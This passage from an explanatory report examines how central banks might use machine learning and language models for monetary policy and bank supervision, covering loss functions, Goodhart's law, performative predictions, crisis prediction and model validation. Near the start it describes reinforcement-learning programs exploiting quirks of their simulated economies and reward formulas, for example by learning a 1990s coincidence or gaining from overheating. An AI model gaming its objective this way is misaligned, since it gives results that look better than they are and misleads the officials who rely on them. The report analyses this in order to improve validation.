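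The choice of simulated economy matters more than the learning. The Taylor rule's loss nearly quadruples between the two economies, although the rule and the period are the same. In the network economy, a higher interest rate *raises* inflation when output is below capacity, the opposite of what economists expect. From about 1990 the Taylor rule keeps the rate too high for this economy, so inflation rises and output falls further. Hinterlang and Tänzer think the network may have learned this pattern from the 1990s, when inflation fell while output recovered, partly because computers were getting cheaper. If so, the simulated economy applies a coincidence from one decade to every period, and part of the 45% improvement comes from exploiting it.

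The learned rules also differ greatly from each other, even though both programs had the same goal. With inflation at 4% and output at capacity, the simplest rule from the linear economy would set the interest rate at 11.3%, while the simplest rule from the network economy would set it at 6.3%.

The researchers also tried the learned linear rules in 11 structural models by other economists. On average, a rule from the network economy that also uses the previous quarter's figures kept inflation and output 19% steadier than the Taylor rule. But the simpler rule, with a loss of 1.18 in the table, did 11% worse than the Taylor rule. The nonlinear rules, which produced the best result, were too complex for these models, so there is no evidence that they work outside the economy that produced them.

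A later experiment, *Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy* (Flak, 2025), adds a penalty for changing the interest rate, which neither bank's mandate includes. In a simulated economy based on US data, the program's losses were 10% to 50% lower than those of Taylor rules. It learned to keep output slightly below capacity, perhaps to guard against sudden inflation, although Flak had not specified this. Members of Congress who voted for maximum employment might object to permanently giving some of it up, but they would not find this policy by reading the loss function.

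In *ABIDES-Economist* (2024), a simulated economy with learning agents, the central bank loses points for missing its inflation target and gains them for the square of total production. The paper describes the aim as meeting inflation targets and boosting production, which is close to the usual summary of a dual mandate. But the reward doesn't account for the economy's capacity. It always rises with output, and each additional unit adds more than the last, so the formula can reward the kind of overheating that the textbook loss penalises.

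The time horizon for scoring is another choice. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, built a system to train a small language model on weighted squared misses in six model economies. They have not yet reported their main results, but they checked the scoring with hand-picked actions. In a simulated recession, a small rate cut worsened the loss from 216 to 219, and a larger one to 248. Most economists would cut rates in a recession, but the score covered too short a period for the benefits to appear, so a model trained on it could learn to do nothing.

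Better algorithms do not necessarily help. *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Wang, 2025) compared nine learning approaches in a model of the US economy. A basic method that keeps a score for each combination of situation and rate change did best, but its results varied so much that the ranking may not be reliable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work by Khundadze and Semmler on a euro area with a northern and a southern bloc. Their learned policy was at least as good on average as a standard method that optimises afresh each period, and it performed better when shocks hit the two blocs differently. But it also controlled public debt and moved money between the blocs, and the ECB has no mandate to do either.

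### Rules, discretion and judgement

Economists have long argued about how much of monetary policy to write down. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the classic case for binding policymakers to rules in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A central bank that promises low inflation has a reason to break the promise once firms and workers have agreed on wages, because surprise inflation would temporarily raise employment. Firms and workers know this, so they agree on higher wages from the start. The country ends up with higher inflation and no more jobs than if the central bank had been unable to break its promise.

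Kydland and Prescott's argument is also a problem for reinforcement learning, because they concluded that control theory, the mathematics behind these experiments, could not be used to plan an economy whose people anticipate policy. Flak replies that reinforcement learning has succeeded in games against human experts, who also anticipate their opponents' moves. This is a reasonable hope, but the public in Flak's simulation lacks such foresight. At the Bank of England, Chen, Cont and colleagues (2025, *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model*) had a household learn instead, while the central bank followed a fixed rule. The household learned slowly, and did not necessarily keep to a good solution once it had found one.

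John Taylor's *Discretion versus Policy Rules in Practice* (1993) introduced the Taylor rule. The rule closely matched the Fed's decisions in the preceding years, but Taylor did not want a committee to follow it mechanically. The Fed now publishes the interest rates that several such rules imply, without committing itself to any of them. Flak hopes that a trained program's rule will one day be a similar input.

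Lars Svensson objected in *What Is Wrong with Taylor Rules?* (2003) that a rule with two inputs leaves out most of what a committee knows. He proposed that a central bank commit to its goals and use all its information and judgement to find the interest rate that best meets them. Reinforcement learning starts with an explicit objective, as Svensson recommends, but usually produces a rule with a few inputs, like Taylor's, so Svensson's objection still applies. The program in Hinterlang and Tänzer's experiment, for example, receives at most four numbers, so it cannot take account of a tax cut that parliament passed yesterday.

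The best argument for writing the objective down is that a program will have one anyway. If λ is written down, members who disagree about the interest rate can find out whether they have different forecasts or value the same outcomes differently. Two departments are also less likely to optimise for different goals without noticing, and elected politicians can object to a λ of 0.25 that they would not see if it were only in the code.

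The best argument against a formula is that it covers only the problems its designers thought of. In March 2020 the Fed's most urgent problem was that the market for US government bonds had stopped working properly, and nobody could have seen this from inflation or the output gap. A published λ can also give a false impression of precision. It multiplies the output gap, which nobody can observe, so a two-point error in estimating capacity could matter more than the choice between 0.25 and 1. Committee members also often agree on a rate for different reasons, and a vote on λ might divide them for no practical benefit.

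These are good reasons not to bind a committee to a formula, but much weaker reasons not to record the formula a model already uses.

### Goals without a good measure

Financial stability is harder to put in a loss function than inflation. It has no official monthly figure, and its absence becomes obvious only in a crisis. Central banks can measure things that often precede crises, such as rapid growth in credit or house prices, but these also occur in healthy expansions. Such measures are proxies for stability, and they may stop tracking it once people respond to them.

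Sweden's central bank had this problem in the early 2010s, when Svensson was one of its deputy governors. Most of the board wanted a higher interest rate than Svensson did, partly because they worried about household debt. Svensson argued that the higher rate raised unemployment and did little to reduce the debt. Both sides could calculate what a rate rise would do to inflation, but neither could say with much confidence how much it would reduce the chance of a crisis, so they could not settle the dispute by comparing losses.

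In 2012, staff at Norway's central bank described a loss function that also penalised interest rates far from their normal level, because long periods of very low rates might encourage risky borrowing. This substitute for measuring risky borrowing directly is easy to compute, but the normal level is itself an estimate, and the penalty applies whether or not anyone is borrowing recklessly.

In supervision, the training data make this difficult. A model that predicts bank failures needs past examples, but authorities often arrange a rescue or a merger before a weak bank collapses. If the analyst labels only formal failures, the model learns to treat banks like the rescued ones as safe, but if the analyst also counts rescues, it learns to predict what authorities chose to do in the past. The Fed's pilot risk model predicts an "adverse outcome", which the inventory does not define.

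### When the goal is an instruction in words

A language model can receive its goal as a sentence, such as "recommend the interest rate that best serves the mandate". Words have an advantage over a formula because they can express the treaty's ranking of goals or an exception for emergencies, and rate-setters can read them without knowing any mathematics. But the model still has to trade off inflation against employment, and the prompt contains no weight λ that anyone can inspect.

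Part of that trade-off comes from the model itself. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Fed staff paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had language models divide money in simple economic games. Most preferred equal splits, and they disliked inequality more than people usually do in such experiments. Rewording the prompt to hide the social setting moved them towards maximising their own payoff. The games did not involve interest rates, but they show that a model can bring preferences nobody specified to a task, and that a change in wording can alter those preferences.

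Judging by the simulated Fed committee, the formal goal may have little effect. Giving the committee an inflation-only mandate barely moved the rate, and targets for average inflation or for total spending in the economy made no clear difference. Kazinnik and Sinclair attribute this partly to the Fed's habit of moving gradually, which limits what any goal can change at one meeting. Another possible reason is that the rest of the prompt also influences the decision. The prompt for members' opinions includes no weights on inflation and employment, but the description of the simulated chair, for example, includes the phrase "inflation is a choice". Replacing four members had a much larger effect than changing the mandate, though over several meetings, so the members' descriptions in effect set the weight λ.

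Dubey and colleagues plan to train a language model on a numerical score, which would make the goal explicit again. In their system, the score depends only on the action the model chooses, so persuasive written reasoning cannot make up for a bad result.

If a model has not been trained this way, staff can estimate its trade-off from its answers. They could present the two options described earlier, 4% inflation with output at capacity or 3% inflation with output 2% below capacity. A model that chooses the second is behaving as if λ were below 0.75. Staff could narrow the range by varying the numbers until the answer changes, and repeating the test with different wording would show whether the model has a stable λ.

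If a supervisor asks a language model to flag "serious" weaknesses in banks' recovery plans, the word "serious" serves as the threshold instead of a number. Staff can test the instruction on old plans whose weaknesses they already know and count the misses and false alarms. The head of supervision can then decide whether 4 misses and 134 false alarms would be better than 10 misses and 30 false alarms.

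## What happens when banks and markets react to a model, or a crisis comes?

A model can have a sensible goal and do well on past data, then fail once a central bank acts on it. Households and banks may change their behaviour in response. Supervisors' actions alter the outcomes they later use to retrain the model. A crisis may also be unlike anything in the data.

### Why a good forecast can be a bad guide to policy

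Robert Lucas made the classic argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He criticised the large statistical models of the time, which implied that a country could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation.

In one of his examples, a firm sees the price of its own product rise but cannot tell whether demand for that product has grown or all prices are rising. It assumes a bit of both and produces somewhat more. For the economy as a whole, this gives:

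*output = normal output + k × (inflation − expected inflation)*

Suppose *k* is 0.5 and everyone expects 2% inflation. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal. An economist with decades of such data would find a stable relationship between inflation and output. But if the central bank starts aiming for 4% every year, firms come to expect 4%, and output returns to normal while inflation stays higher.

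Adding earlier inflation rates to the economist's equation would not have improved its fit, so nothing in the old data would have warned the economist. A random forest trained on the same data would presumably find the same relationship.

Expectations can also change the size of a policy's effect. Lucas calculated that the effect of an investment tax credit could be about 4.5 times as large if firms expected it to last a year on average as it would be if they expected it to be permanent. He thought a more realistic model would give a somewhat smaller ratio.

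Lucas thought his critique mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasting, so a nowcast of growth is fairly safe. The programs that learned to set interest rates are much more exposed to the critique, because their simulated economies used fixed equations estimated under past Fed policy, which did not let people notice and respond when the central bank changed its rule.

More data can help if they include changes in policy. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, draw on work by the economist Christopher Sims to argue that a neural network could learn how people react from the many policies that governments have already tried. It would still have no data on how people react to a new policy. Lucas advised announcing and explaining policy rules, since people respond more predictably to a rule they understand. Bank supervisors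 can follow this advice only up to a point, because a bank that knows the rule may exploit it.

### From money targets to supervisory scores

According to Goodhart's law, a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it to control people's behaviour. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, presented the idea at a conference in Sydney in 1975. His *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984) examines the troubled British experience that led to it.

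In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to target the measure that had tracked spending most closely. By 1975 many of the links between money and spending had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that had become targets. In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls his law a humorous "throwaway line" based on limited observation.

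The oil shock of 1973 probably explains part of the breakdown. Luck may explain some of the rest, since a measure chosen from several because it best fit past data is likely to do worse afterwards, even if nobody responds to it. A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, describes a study of several countries. In each country, the targeted measure behaved differently from the others. This supports Goodhart, though luck in the original choice of measure could also have contributed.

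A supervisory score can fail in the same way. Suppose a model has learned that banks often fail when their liquid assets (cash and securities they can sell quickly) are below 10% of total assets at the end of a quarter. A bank has $10 billion of assets, of which $800 million, or 8%, are liquid. On the last day of the quarter it borrows $300 million and keeps it as cash, which raises its ratio to 10.7%, so the model no longer flags it. It repays the loan the next morning. Another bank sells $300 million of its loans and keeps the cash for good, which makes it easier to pay depositors who leave. The quarterly filings would show an improvement at both banks.

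Something like this happened on a large scale before the 2008 crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that the reported capital of institutions that later failed gave no sign of trouble. Money launderers also adapt, according to the BIS, by splitting large sums into small transfers to stay below the thresholds that trigger alerts.

Banks sometimes respond to a model by reporting more honestly. In the Brazilian study of early-warning alerts, banks learned what supervisors cared about and began to report bad loans that they had probably been hiding. A ratio is safer to use in a score if a bank can improve it only by becoming sounder, but such ratios are hard to find.

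Keeping the score secret makes it harder to exploit. But Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, warn that others can work out the aims of a program with fixed objectives by interacting with it repeatedly. A bank that files four returns a year would learn slowly, but a consultant with many client banks could learn faster. Supervisors may also not look hard for manipulation. Goodhart observed that authorities that set a target want to show that it has been met. A head of supervision who can report a fall in the number of flagged banks has little reason to ask how the banks achieved this.

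Supervisors could also ask banks how they would react. In a recent exercise, the Bank of England asked financial firms how they would respond to a market shock, combined their answers, and then asked again. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, propose letting an authority's AI question the AI systems of private firms, which would allow many more rounds of questions. The answers would make up for the lack of past data on a new policy, but a bank might configure its system to give answers that suit the bank.

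### Successful interventions can look like false alarms

A model's predictions can also spoil its future training data when nobody tries to manipulate it. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 banks, and supervisors intervene at all of them:

| | Flagged banks | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of banks | 100 | 900 |
| Failures if supervisors do nothing | 30 (30%) | 45 (5%) |
| Failures after supervisors act | 5 (5%) | 45 (5%) |

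The supervisors have saved 25 banks. But if an analyst retrains the model on these results, the data will contain 100 banks with the warning signs and only five failures. Banks without the signs failed just as often, so the retrained model no longer links the signs to higher risk. It stops flagging such banks, supervisors stop visiting them, and about 30 in every 100 fail. The next retraining restores the link. Keeping the older data would reduce the error but not remove it. With 100 flagged banks from before the interventions and 100 from after, the estimated risk would be 17.5%, still far below the true 30%.

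A review of the model's accuracy would have the same problem. Of the 100 flagged banks, 95 survived, and a reviewer might count all 95 as false alarms when only 70 were.

A model can also get the effect of interest rates wrong in this way. If a central bank offset every inflationary shock perfectly, inflation would stay at its target while the interest rate moved up and down. A model trained on that record could predict that changing the interest rate has no effect on inflation.

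Computer scientists call predictions that change what they predict "performative". *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) builds this feedback into a theoretical model of financial markets and recommends that stress tests include its second-round effects. The paper acknowledges that this recommendation follows from the model's assumptions.

### Finding out what would have happened

The simplest remedy is to record every intervention, with its date and what supervisors required. Analysts can then see that a bank survived only after an intervention, such as an order to raise capital, and need not label it as safe. But if supervisors act at every flagged bank, the record has no untouched flagged banks for comparison. Experts could judge which banks would have failed without intervention, but the model would then learn the experts' beliefs. Much supervisory pressure is also informal,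 and a phone call raising concerns may never be recorded.

An analyst could instead estimate the effect of intervening by comparing banks just above the model's cut-off with banks just below it. The two groups should be similar, except that supervisors intervened only at the banks above the cut-off. If five of the 50 banks just below the cut-off fail and two of the 50 just above it do, intervention seems to have reduced the failure rate from 10% to 4%. The difference is only three banks, though, so it could easily be due to chance. The analyst also learns little about the riskiest banks, which are far above the cut-off. And the method doesn't work if supervisors often overrule the model or banks learn how to keep their scores just below the cut-off.

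The most reliable method is to leave a randomly chosen group of flagged banks alone. If supervisors did this with 20 of the 100 banks in the example, about six would fail, five of which they could have saved. Few supervisors could defend allowing five avoidable failures to get better data. A failing bank can also damage its lenders and frighten depositors elsewhere. The comparison would be imperfect too, because supervisors' actions at one bank can affect neighbouring banks, as they did in Brazil.

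Supervisors could run milder experiments, such as randomly choosing which flagged banks to visit first or adding a few unflagged banks to each year's examinations. The extra examinations would show what the model is missing without withholding protection from any bank, but not how many flagged banks would have failed without help. Supervisors could also train the model to predict what examiners find, such as hidden loan losses, because examiners find these before they intervene.

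### Where Daníelsson and colleagues expect AI to fail

Daníelsson and colleagues divide financial oversight into two kinds of work. They expect AI to do well at the first, day-to-day control of fraud, rule-breaking and ordinary losses, which has written rules and provides many similar cases. The second is preventing systemic crises, in which much of the financial system stops working. The typical OECD country has had such a crisis in only one year out of 43, and each crisis differs from the last in important details.

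They compare two events to show why past losses are a poor guide. The stock market crash of October 1987 cost US investors about $600 billion in a day and had almost no effect on the rest of the economy. Before the 2008 crisis, the market for subprime mortgages (home loans to risky borrowers) was worth less than $1.2 trillion. If half the borrowers had defaulted and lenders had recovered half the money on those loans, the loss would have been under $300 billion. Yet the threat of such losses nearly brought down the financial system because it exposed links between institutions that nobody had noticed. A program that ranked dangers by the size of the loss would have put these two events in the wrong order.

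The objective is also unclear. An instruction to keep the financial system stable does not tell a program how to weigh losses to rich and poor households, and politicians may change the priorities during the crisis itself. Danielsson and Uthemann apply criteria like these to the tasks of financial authorities. These are some of their ratings:

| Task | Data | Objectives | Consequences of mistakes |
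|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and consumer protection | Ample | Clear | Small |
| Routine forecasting | Ample | Mostly clear | Moderate |
| Failure of a small bank | Limited | Clear | Moderate |
| Failure of a large bank | Rare | Complex | Severe |
| Global systemic crisis | Very rare or not available | Complex and conflicting | Very severe |

The ratings are the researchers' judgement, not test results, but they do point to a practical danger. Officials may come to trust AI on the tasks near the top of the table and then rely on it for those further down, where they need it most but it is least reliable.

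### When everyone uses similar models

Markets are steadier when investors disagree, because some buy while others sell. If many firms use similar models trained on the same data, they may all try to sell at once. This danger long predates today's AI. Trading programs that sold automatically as prices fell helped cause the 1987 crash. One central bank that is testing AI for market monitoring told OMFIF's working group that wider use of AI in trading could make a crisis unfold in minutes rather than days.

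Danielsson and Uthemann study such a rush in a mathematical model where each investor chooses to run or stay. The system survives if the share of investors who get out is smaller than its resilience, a number between 0 and 1. AI investors always get out when they try, while human investors succeed only with probability *p*. If *m* is the share of investors that are AI, a crisis happens when resilience is below:

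*threshold = (cost of staying ÷ payoff if no crisis occurs) × [(1 − m) × p + m]*

Suppose staying costs half of what it pays in good times and *p* is 0.6. With only human investors, the threshold is 0.3. If half the investors are AI, the threshold rises to 0.4, so a system with a resilience of 0.35 would survive with only human investors but collapse with this mix.

This result depends on speed, so anything that helped investors leave faster would have the same effect. Similarity has a separate effect. When investors rely heavily on the same public signal, they can coordinate on either running or staying, which makes the outcome harder to predict. Better private information does not raise the threshold, but it makes a run more complete once resilience is below it. The model shows how AI could make crises worse. It is not evidence that AI has done so, and *p* and *m* are not estimated from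 market data.

Central banks can add to the problem by buying AI from the same suppliers as the banks they oversee. Suppose a bank's risk model misses 10% of dangerous positions, and so does its supervisor's. If the two models' errors are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous positions will get past both, but if the bank and its supervisor use the same model, 10% will. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore advise authorities to use different models from those used by the firms they regulate, and to consult several suppliers on important questions.

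A second supplier may provide less protection than it seems to if its product runs on the same foundation model as the first. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj, 2026), a theoretical paper by an author at the Cleveland Fed, studies many AI agents built on a common foundation model. Differences between the agents can limit how far a fault spreads, but some systemic risk remains as long as they share an underlying exposure. A central bank would therefore need to know which foundation model underlies each product it buys.

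Danielsson and Uthemann also want central banks to set up emergency lending that starts automatically when prices fall by a fixed amount. AI traders that factored in this lending would have no reason to bet on a larger fall. But a published trigger is also subject to Goodhart's law, because banks might take more risk if they knew exactly when help would arrive.

### How well does machine learning predict crises?

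A model can predict crises better than chance only if they have something in common. In *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2021) tested prediction models on data from 17 countries between 1870 and 2016. Most of the nonlinear machine learning models predicted crises outside their training data better than logistic regression, the standard statistical method. The two predictors in the title are rapid growth in lending and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates.

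In *Answering the Queen* (2021), Fouliard, Howell and colleagues combined many forecasting models and updated the weight on each as new data came in. They report that this method predicted systemic crises three years ahead in most cases.

Machine learning had a poor record of predicting banking crises in a 2019 study by Beutel and colleagues, which the BIS economist Gaston Gelos cites in a presentation. Gelos notes that studies with more positive results define financial crises more broadly. Hindsight may also improve those results, because researchers now know that credit booms are worth including.

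Even a good model would raise many false alarms. If one year in 43 is a crisis year, 430 years of data from different countries would contain about 10 crisis years. A model that caught eight of them and wrongly flagged a fifth of the calm years would raise 92 alarms, 84 of them false. An alarm from such a model could still justify asking banks to hold a little more capital, but hardly anything drastic.

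Market stress is easier to study than systemic crises because it varies constantly and so provides more data. Aldasoro, Hördahl and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning*, built indicators of conditions in the US markets for government bonds, foreign exchange and short-term loans, and used random forests to forecast the full range of their possible values. They report a quantile loss up to 27% lower than that of models that use only an indicator's past values, with the largest gains three to twelve months ahead. The improvement is substantial, but 27% is the best case, and a lower average loss does not show how many episodes of stress the forests would have predicted.

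*Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets* (Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs that currency trading has stopped working properly. Buying yen with euros should cost about the same as buying dollars with the euros and then yen with the dollars. Traders normally profit from any gap until it closes, so a persistent gap is a sign of trouble. A recurrent neural network, which processes data in time order, forecasts these gaps 60 working days ahead and shows which inputs matter most. Those inputs then guide a language model's search for news that might explain the warning. This gives staff something to investigate, but the language model may well find a plausible explanation for a false alarm too.

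A January 2026 overview by the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, where Daníelsson and Uthemann work, calls machine learning a promising alternative to older warning models, which often raise too many false alarms. Daníelsson and Uthemann concede in a footnote that AI can predict crises more precisely, though perhaps not unprecedented ones, but elsewhere in the same paper they write that AI "will not be very helpful in predicting and preventing crises". That seems too pessimistic. By their own account, every crisis grows out of the same weaknesses, such as excessive borrowing, and a model can measure borrowing even if it cannot predict what will set off the next panic.

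### Human policymakers miss crises too

Officials did not foresee the 2008 crisis either, so a model does not have to be very good to improve on their record. Daníelsson and colleagues accept this, but they argue for keeping people in charge because, once a crisis starts, officials can change their objectives, share confidential information and invent solutions. In 1992, for example, Sweden separated the bad loans of failing banks from their healthy business, an approach that other countries later copied.

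But this compares AI with people at their best. In the early 1930s, the Fed let thousands of American banks fail, which deepened the Great Depression. Officials under pressure can also repeat one another's mistakes, much as similar models do.

Part of the argument is also out of date. Daníelsson and colleagues wrote their first version in 2017 and assumed a program that needs a precise objective. A current language model accepts a vague instruction, can ask what it means, and can reason about situations outside its training data. Past crises are hard to use as a test of its advice, because its training data includes many accounts of how the 2008 financial crisis turned out.

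Danielsson and Uthemann suggest testing AI on hypothetical crises in tabletop exercises. An invented crisis avoids the leakage problem but has no known right answer, so experienced officials would have to judge the responses. If human teams did the same exercise and the judges did not know which responses came from AI, a central bank could at least find out whether its own officials do better.

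## How does a central bank check that a model is fit for use?

Validation means having people who did not build a model test whether it is fit for its intended use. Statisticians have good methods for validating forecasting models, but central banks rarely have enough data to get a clear answer from them. Language models are harder to test, because their training data may include accounts of the past events that validators would use as test cases. The Fed has published an unusually full account of how it validates its own models, but the account covers its stress tests of large banks, which rely mostly on conventional statistics.

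### From a stated purpose to a rule for withdrawal

Suppose economists at a central bank have built a random forest that forecasts inflation six months ahead, and they want to show its forecasts to the rate-setting committee. The validators first need a written statement of the model's purpose that specifies which measure of inflation it forecasts, how far ahead, who will read the forecasts and what they may do with them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends such a statement to commercial banks because it helps determine which data and tests are suitable. The guidance also warns that an accurate model can carry high risk if people misuse it. For example, the forest might describe the risks to inflation well but be useless for choosing between two interest rates.

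Next, the validators rerun the forest on past data as they stood at the time, before later revisions. If the first estimate of growth for a quarter was 0.1% and the current one is 0.6%, a test that uses 0.6% includes information that no committee had at the time. The validators also leave out figures that had not yet been published. If the statistics office publishes February's industrial production in April, a test of a forecast made in February cannot use that figure.

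An average error of 0.7 percentage points means little by itself, so the validators compare the forest with a simple benchmark, such as repeating the latest inflation rate, and with the model the bank already uses. They should also ask how many versions the builders tried, because the builders will have submitted the one that scored best, and it may have done so by luck. Suppose they tried 20 versions that were no better than the benchmark, and each had a 5% chance of looking significantly better by luck. If the results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one looked better. The real figure would be lower because versions of the same model tend to make similar errors.

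If the forest also gives probabilities, the validators check whether they are calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Suppose the forest gives a 90% range for inflation each quarter. Over 40 quarters, inflation should fall outside the range about four times. Six misses would not be worrying, because a perfectly calibrated model would have six or more 21% of the time. Eight would be more suspicious, because such a model would have eight or more only about 4% of the time. These percentages assume that the misses are unrelated. In practice, misses often cluster, and eight in a row during one surge in inflation may amount to a single failure. Validators also have to check the width of the range, since inflation would almost never fall outside a range from −5% to 20%, but a range that wide would be of no use to the committee.

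The validators then change the inputs to see how the forecast changes. They can remove an indicator, delay another by a month, or add errors as large as the revisions statisticians usually make. If dropping one business survey moves the forecast from 2.5% to 4%, the committee should know how heavily the forecast depends on that survey. Validators can also enter energy prices higher than any in the training data and note the price at which the forest's forecast stops responding.

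Validators can run a similar test on a language model that sorts banks' letters into urgent and not urgent by rewording the instruction without changing its meaning. If the two wordings produce different labels for 15% of the letters, one label must be wrong in each of those cases, so the average error rate of the two wordings is at least 7.5%. Validators can calculate this minimum without knowing the correct label for any letter. Matching labels are much weaker evidence that the model is accurate, because it can make the same mistake under both wordings.

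US regulators describe good validation as "effective challenge". The people who do it need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get something changed. Standing is easy to neglect. A junior analyst may have the expertise and independence to find a flaw in the chief economist's preferred model but lack the standing to get it fixed.

Validation normally comes before a model's first use, but the US guidance allows urgent exceptions, with limits on the model's use or closer monitoring until it is validated. Central banks would often need such an exception. In March 2020, for example, an economist with a new weekly indicator of economic activity could hardly have waited months for a full review.

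After a model is released, staff compare each forecast with the outcome. A language model from an outside supplier also needs regular retesting, because the supplier may change it while the central bank's own program stays the same. Staff can rerun the model on a fixed set of test documents after every update. The US guidance recommends validating a supplier's product and monitoring its results, even though the supplier may withhold its code, data or methods.

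The central bank also needs a rule for withdrawing the model, preferably written before release, when nobody yet has a bad forecast to defend. For example, staff might stop showing the forest's forecasts if its average error over eight quarters is more than 50% above the benchmark's. A fixed limit on the error would work badly, because nearly every forecast of Czech inflation in 2022 was several points too low, and staff would have had to withdraw all the models at once under a two-point limit. An eight-quarter rule will sometimes remove a good model after a run of bad luck, but this does little harm if the old model is still running beside it.

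### Why forty quarters settle so little

Suppose the forest's average error over 40 quarters is 0.45 percentage points and the benchmark's is 0.50. A 10% improvement over ten years sounds convincing. To check whether it could be luck, the validators take the benchmark's error minus the forest's in each quarter. These gaps average 0.05 points, but they vary a lot, because in some quarters the forest is much closer and in others the benchmark is. Suppose their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.3 points. Then:

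*standard error of the average gap = 0.3 ÷ √40 ≈ 0.047*

*95% range = 0.05 ± 1.96 × 0.047, or about −0.04 to 0.14*

On these data, the forest could therefore be anywhere from slightly worse than the benchmark to more than a quarter better. If the gap and its spread stayed the same, the range would exclude zero only after about 139 quarters, or nearly 35 years. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, a central bank would need about 283 quarters, or 71 years, of data, and the economy would change substantially over that time.

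The calculation is also optimistic for forecasts several quarters ahead, because one shock can cause errors in several overlapping forecasts. Forty such forecasts therefore contain less information than 40 independent ones. The Czech live test comparing a forest model with economists is much shorter still.

Supervisors can test a model on more banks than economists have quarters of data, but few of those banks fail. Suppose a risk model flagged 16 of the 20 banks that later failed, a catch rate of 80%. The 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate is roughly 58% to 92%. A head of supervision might accept a model that catches 92% of failures but reject one that catches 58%, so 20 failures may be too few to decide whether to use this model.

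Validators can get more data by using monthly figures or pooling several countries, if the countries are similar enough. Often they will still be unable to choose between two models on accuracy. They can reasonably choose the one that is cheaper to run, easier to explain or less likely to fail badly. They may also learn more from studying the five largest errors than from the average of all 40.

### Testing a model that has already read the answers

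Look-ahead leakage occurs when a model tested on a past period has already learned from later data. Validators can easily prevent it in a random forest by deleting the later rows and retraining the model. They cannot remove later information from a language model this way, because training spreads what the model learns from billions of passages across its parameters, and a central bank that buys the finished model cannot retrain it without the text written after, say, 2007.

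In *Total Recall*, a Fed staff study, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked language models to estimate historical economic figures and the dates those figures were first available. The models estimated some recent statistics precisely but did worse on older ones.

The models' mistakes matter as much as their correct answers. The models mixed first estimates with later revisions. If the first estimate of growth was 1% and the final one 2%, a model that gives 1.6% is using information that nobody had at the time. The models also mixed figures for neighbouring periods. If the economy grew by 2% in one quarter and shrank by 4% in the next, a model that gives 0.5% for the earlier quarter is already using information about the recession, and a forecast based on that figure will look more accurate than it should.

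The models often gave the correct release date for an individual series, but small errors add up across many series. If a model has a 95% chance of correctly identifying whether each of 15 figures is out yet, and its errors are independent, it gets all 15 right only 46% of the time. Crane and colleagues found that on a typical day a model was likely to treat some unreleased data as available. A model therefore cannot reliably follow an instruction to use only the information available on 1 March 2015.

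Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, argue that nobody can trust a language model's economic forecasts for any period its training data cover. They found that models could recall exact values of economic and financial data from before the end of their training. Models told to ignore everything after a given date were still as accurate as when they simply recalled the figures. Masking names and dates also failed, because the models worked them out from small clues, much as a reader could identify Lehman Brothers from a description of an investment bank that collapsed one September after 158 years in business.

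Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that correct "forecasts" of past data cannot show whether a model inferred the figures or memorised them. If a model gives 9% inflation for a past quarter in which inflation was 9%, it may have inferred the figure from data before that quarter or reproduced it from its training data. Even a thousand such successes would fit both explanations equally well. A model that fails to give the figure when asked directly may still have absorbed it in some other form. The researchers therefore treat any evidence of memorisation as a lower bound on how much the model has memorised.

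This rules out much of the published evidence on language models as forecasters, including most of the simulated Fed's backtest, since GPT-4o can recall nearly all the Fed's past decisions. Recall of later events matters less in other uses. If a model labels a sentence from 2005 as hawkish, training data about 2006 does little to help it match an expert's label, though the training data may include the labelled data set itself.

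A central bank that tests a model only in simulation can approve one that forecasts poorly in real use. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan, 2026), a paper by San Francisco Fed economists, tested ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation both in simulation and in real time. In the simulated tests, where the prompt placed the model at an earlier date, its forecasts were about as good as existing benchmarks. The forecasts collected in real time were largely inaccurate and stale.

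Testing a model only on events after its training data end is the simplest remedy, but the sample is tiny. If a model's data end in December 2025, staff can test it on official growth figures for at most three quarters by the end of 2026, while the calculation above needed decades of data. Suppliers also replace their models every few months, so a supplier may withdraw a model just as the central bank finishes testing it. A model that can search the web has no fixed end date unless staff switch the search off.

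Researchers have also trained series of language models, each only on text written up to a certain year. The model for 2007 can then forecast 2008 without having been trained on accounts of what happened. Training a separate model for each year is expensive, so researchers have kept these models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A good result shows that the small model can forecast, but it is little evidence about the large one a central bank would want to use. The dates on the text also need checking, because a web page from 2006 may include a paragraph added in 2010.

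To test a model that reviews documents, validators can write a recovery plan for a fictional bank, plant ten faults in it and count how many the model finds. The plan cannot have been in the model's training data, and the validators know which faults they planted. The faults need to be as subtle as real ones, so writing them probably requires an experienced examiner.

### What a Shapley value explains

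Validators also want to know why a model gave a certain answer. Shapley values help explain this by dividing a model's forecast among its inputs. Suppose a model forecasts inflation from two inputs, energy prices and the public's expectations. The program treats an input as unknown by replacing it with typical past values.

| Inputs the model knows | Inflation forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2% |
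| Energy prices only | 3% |
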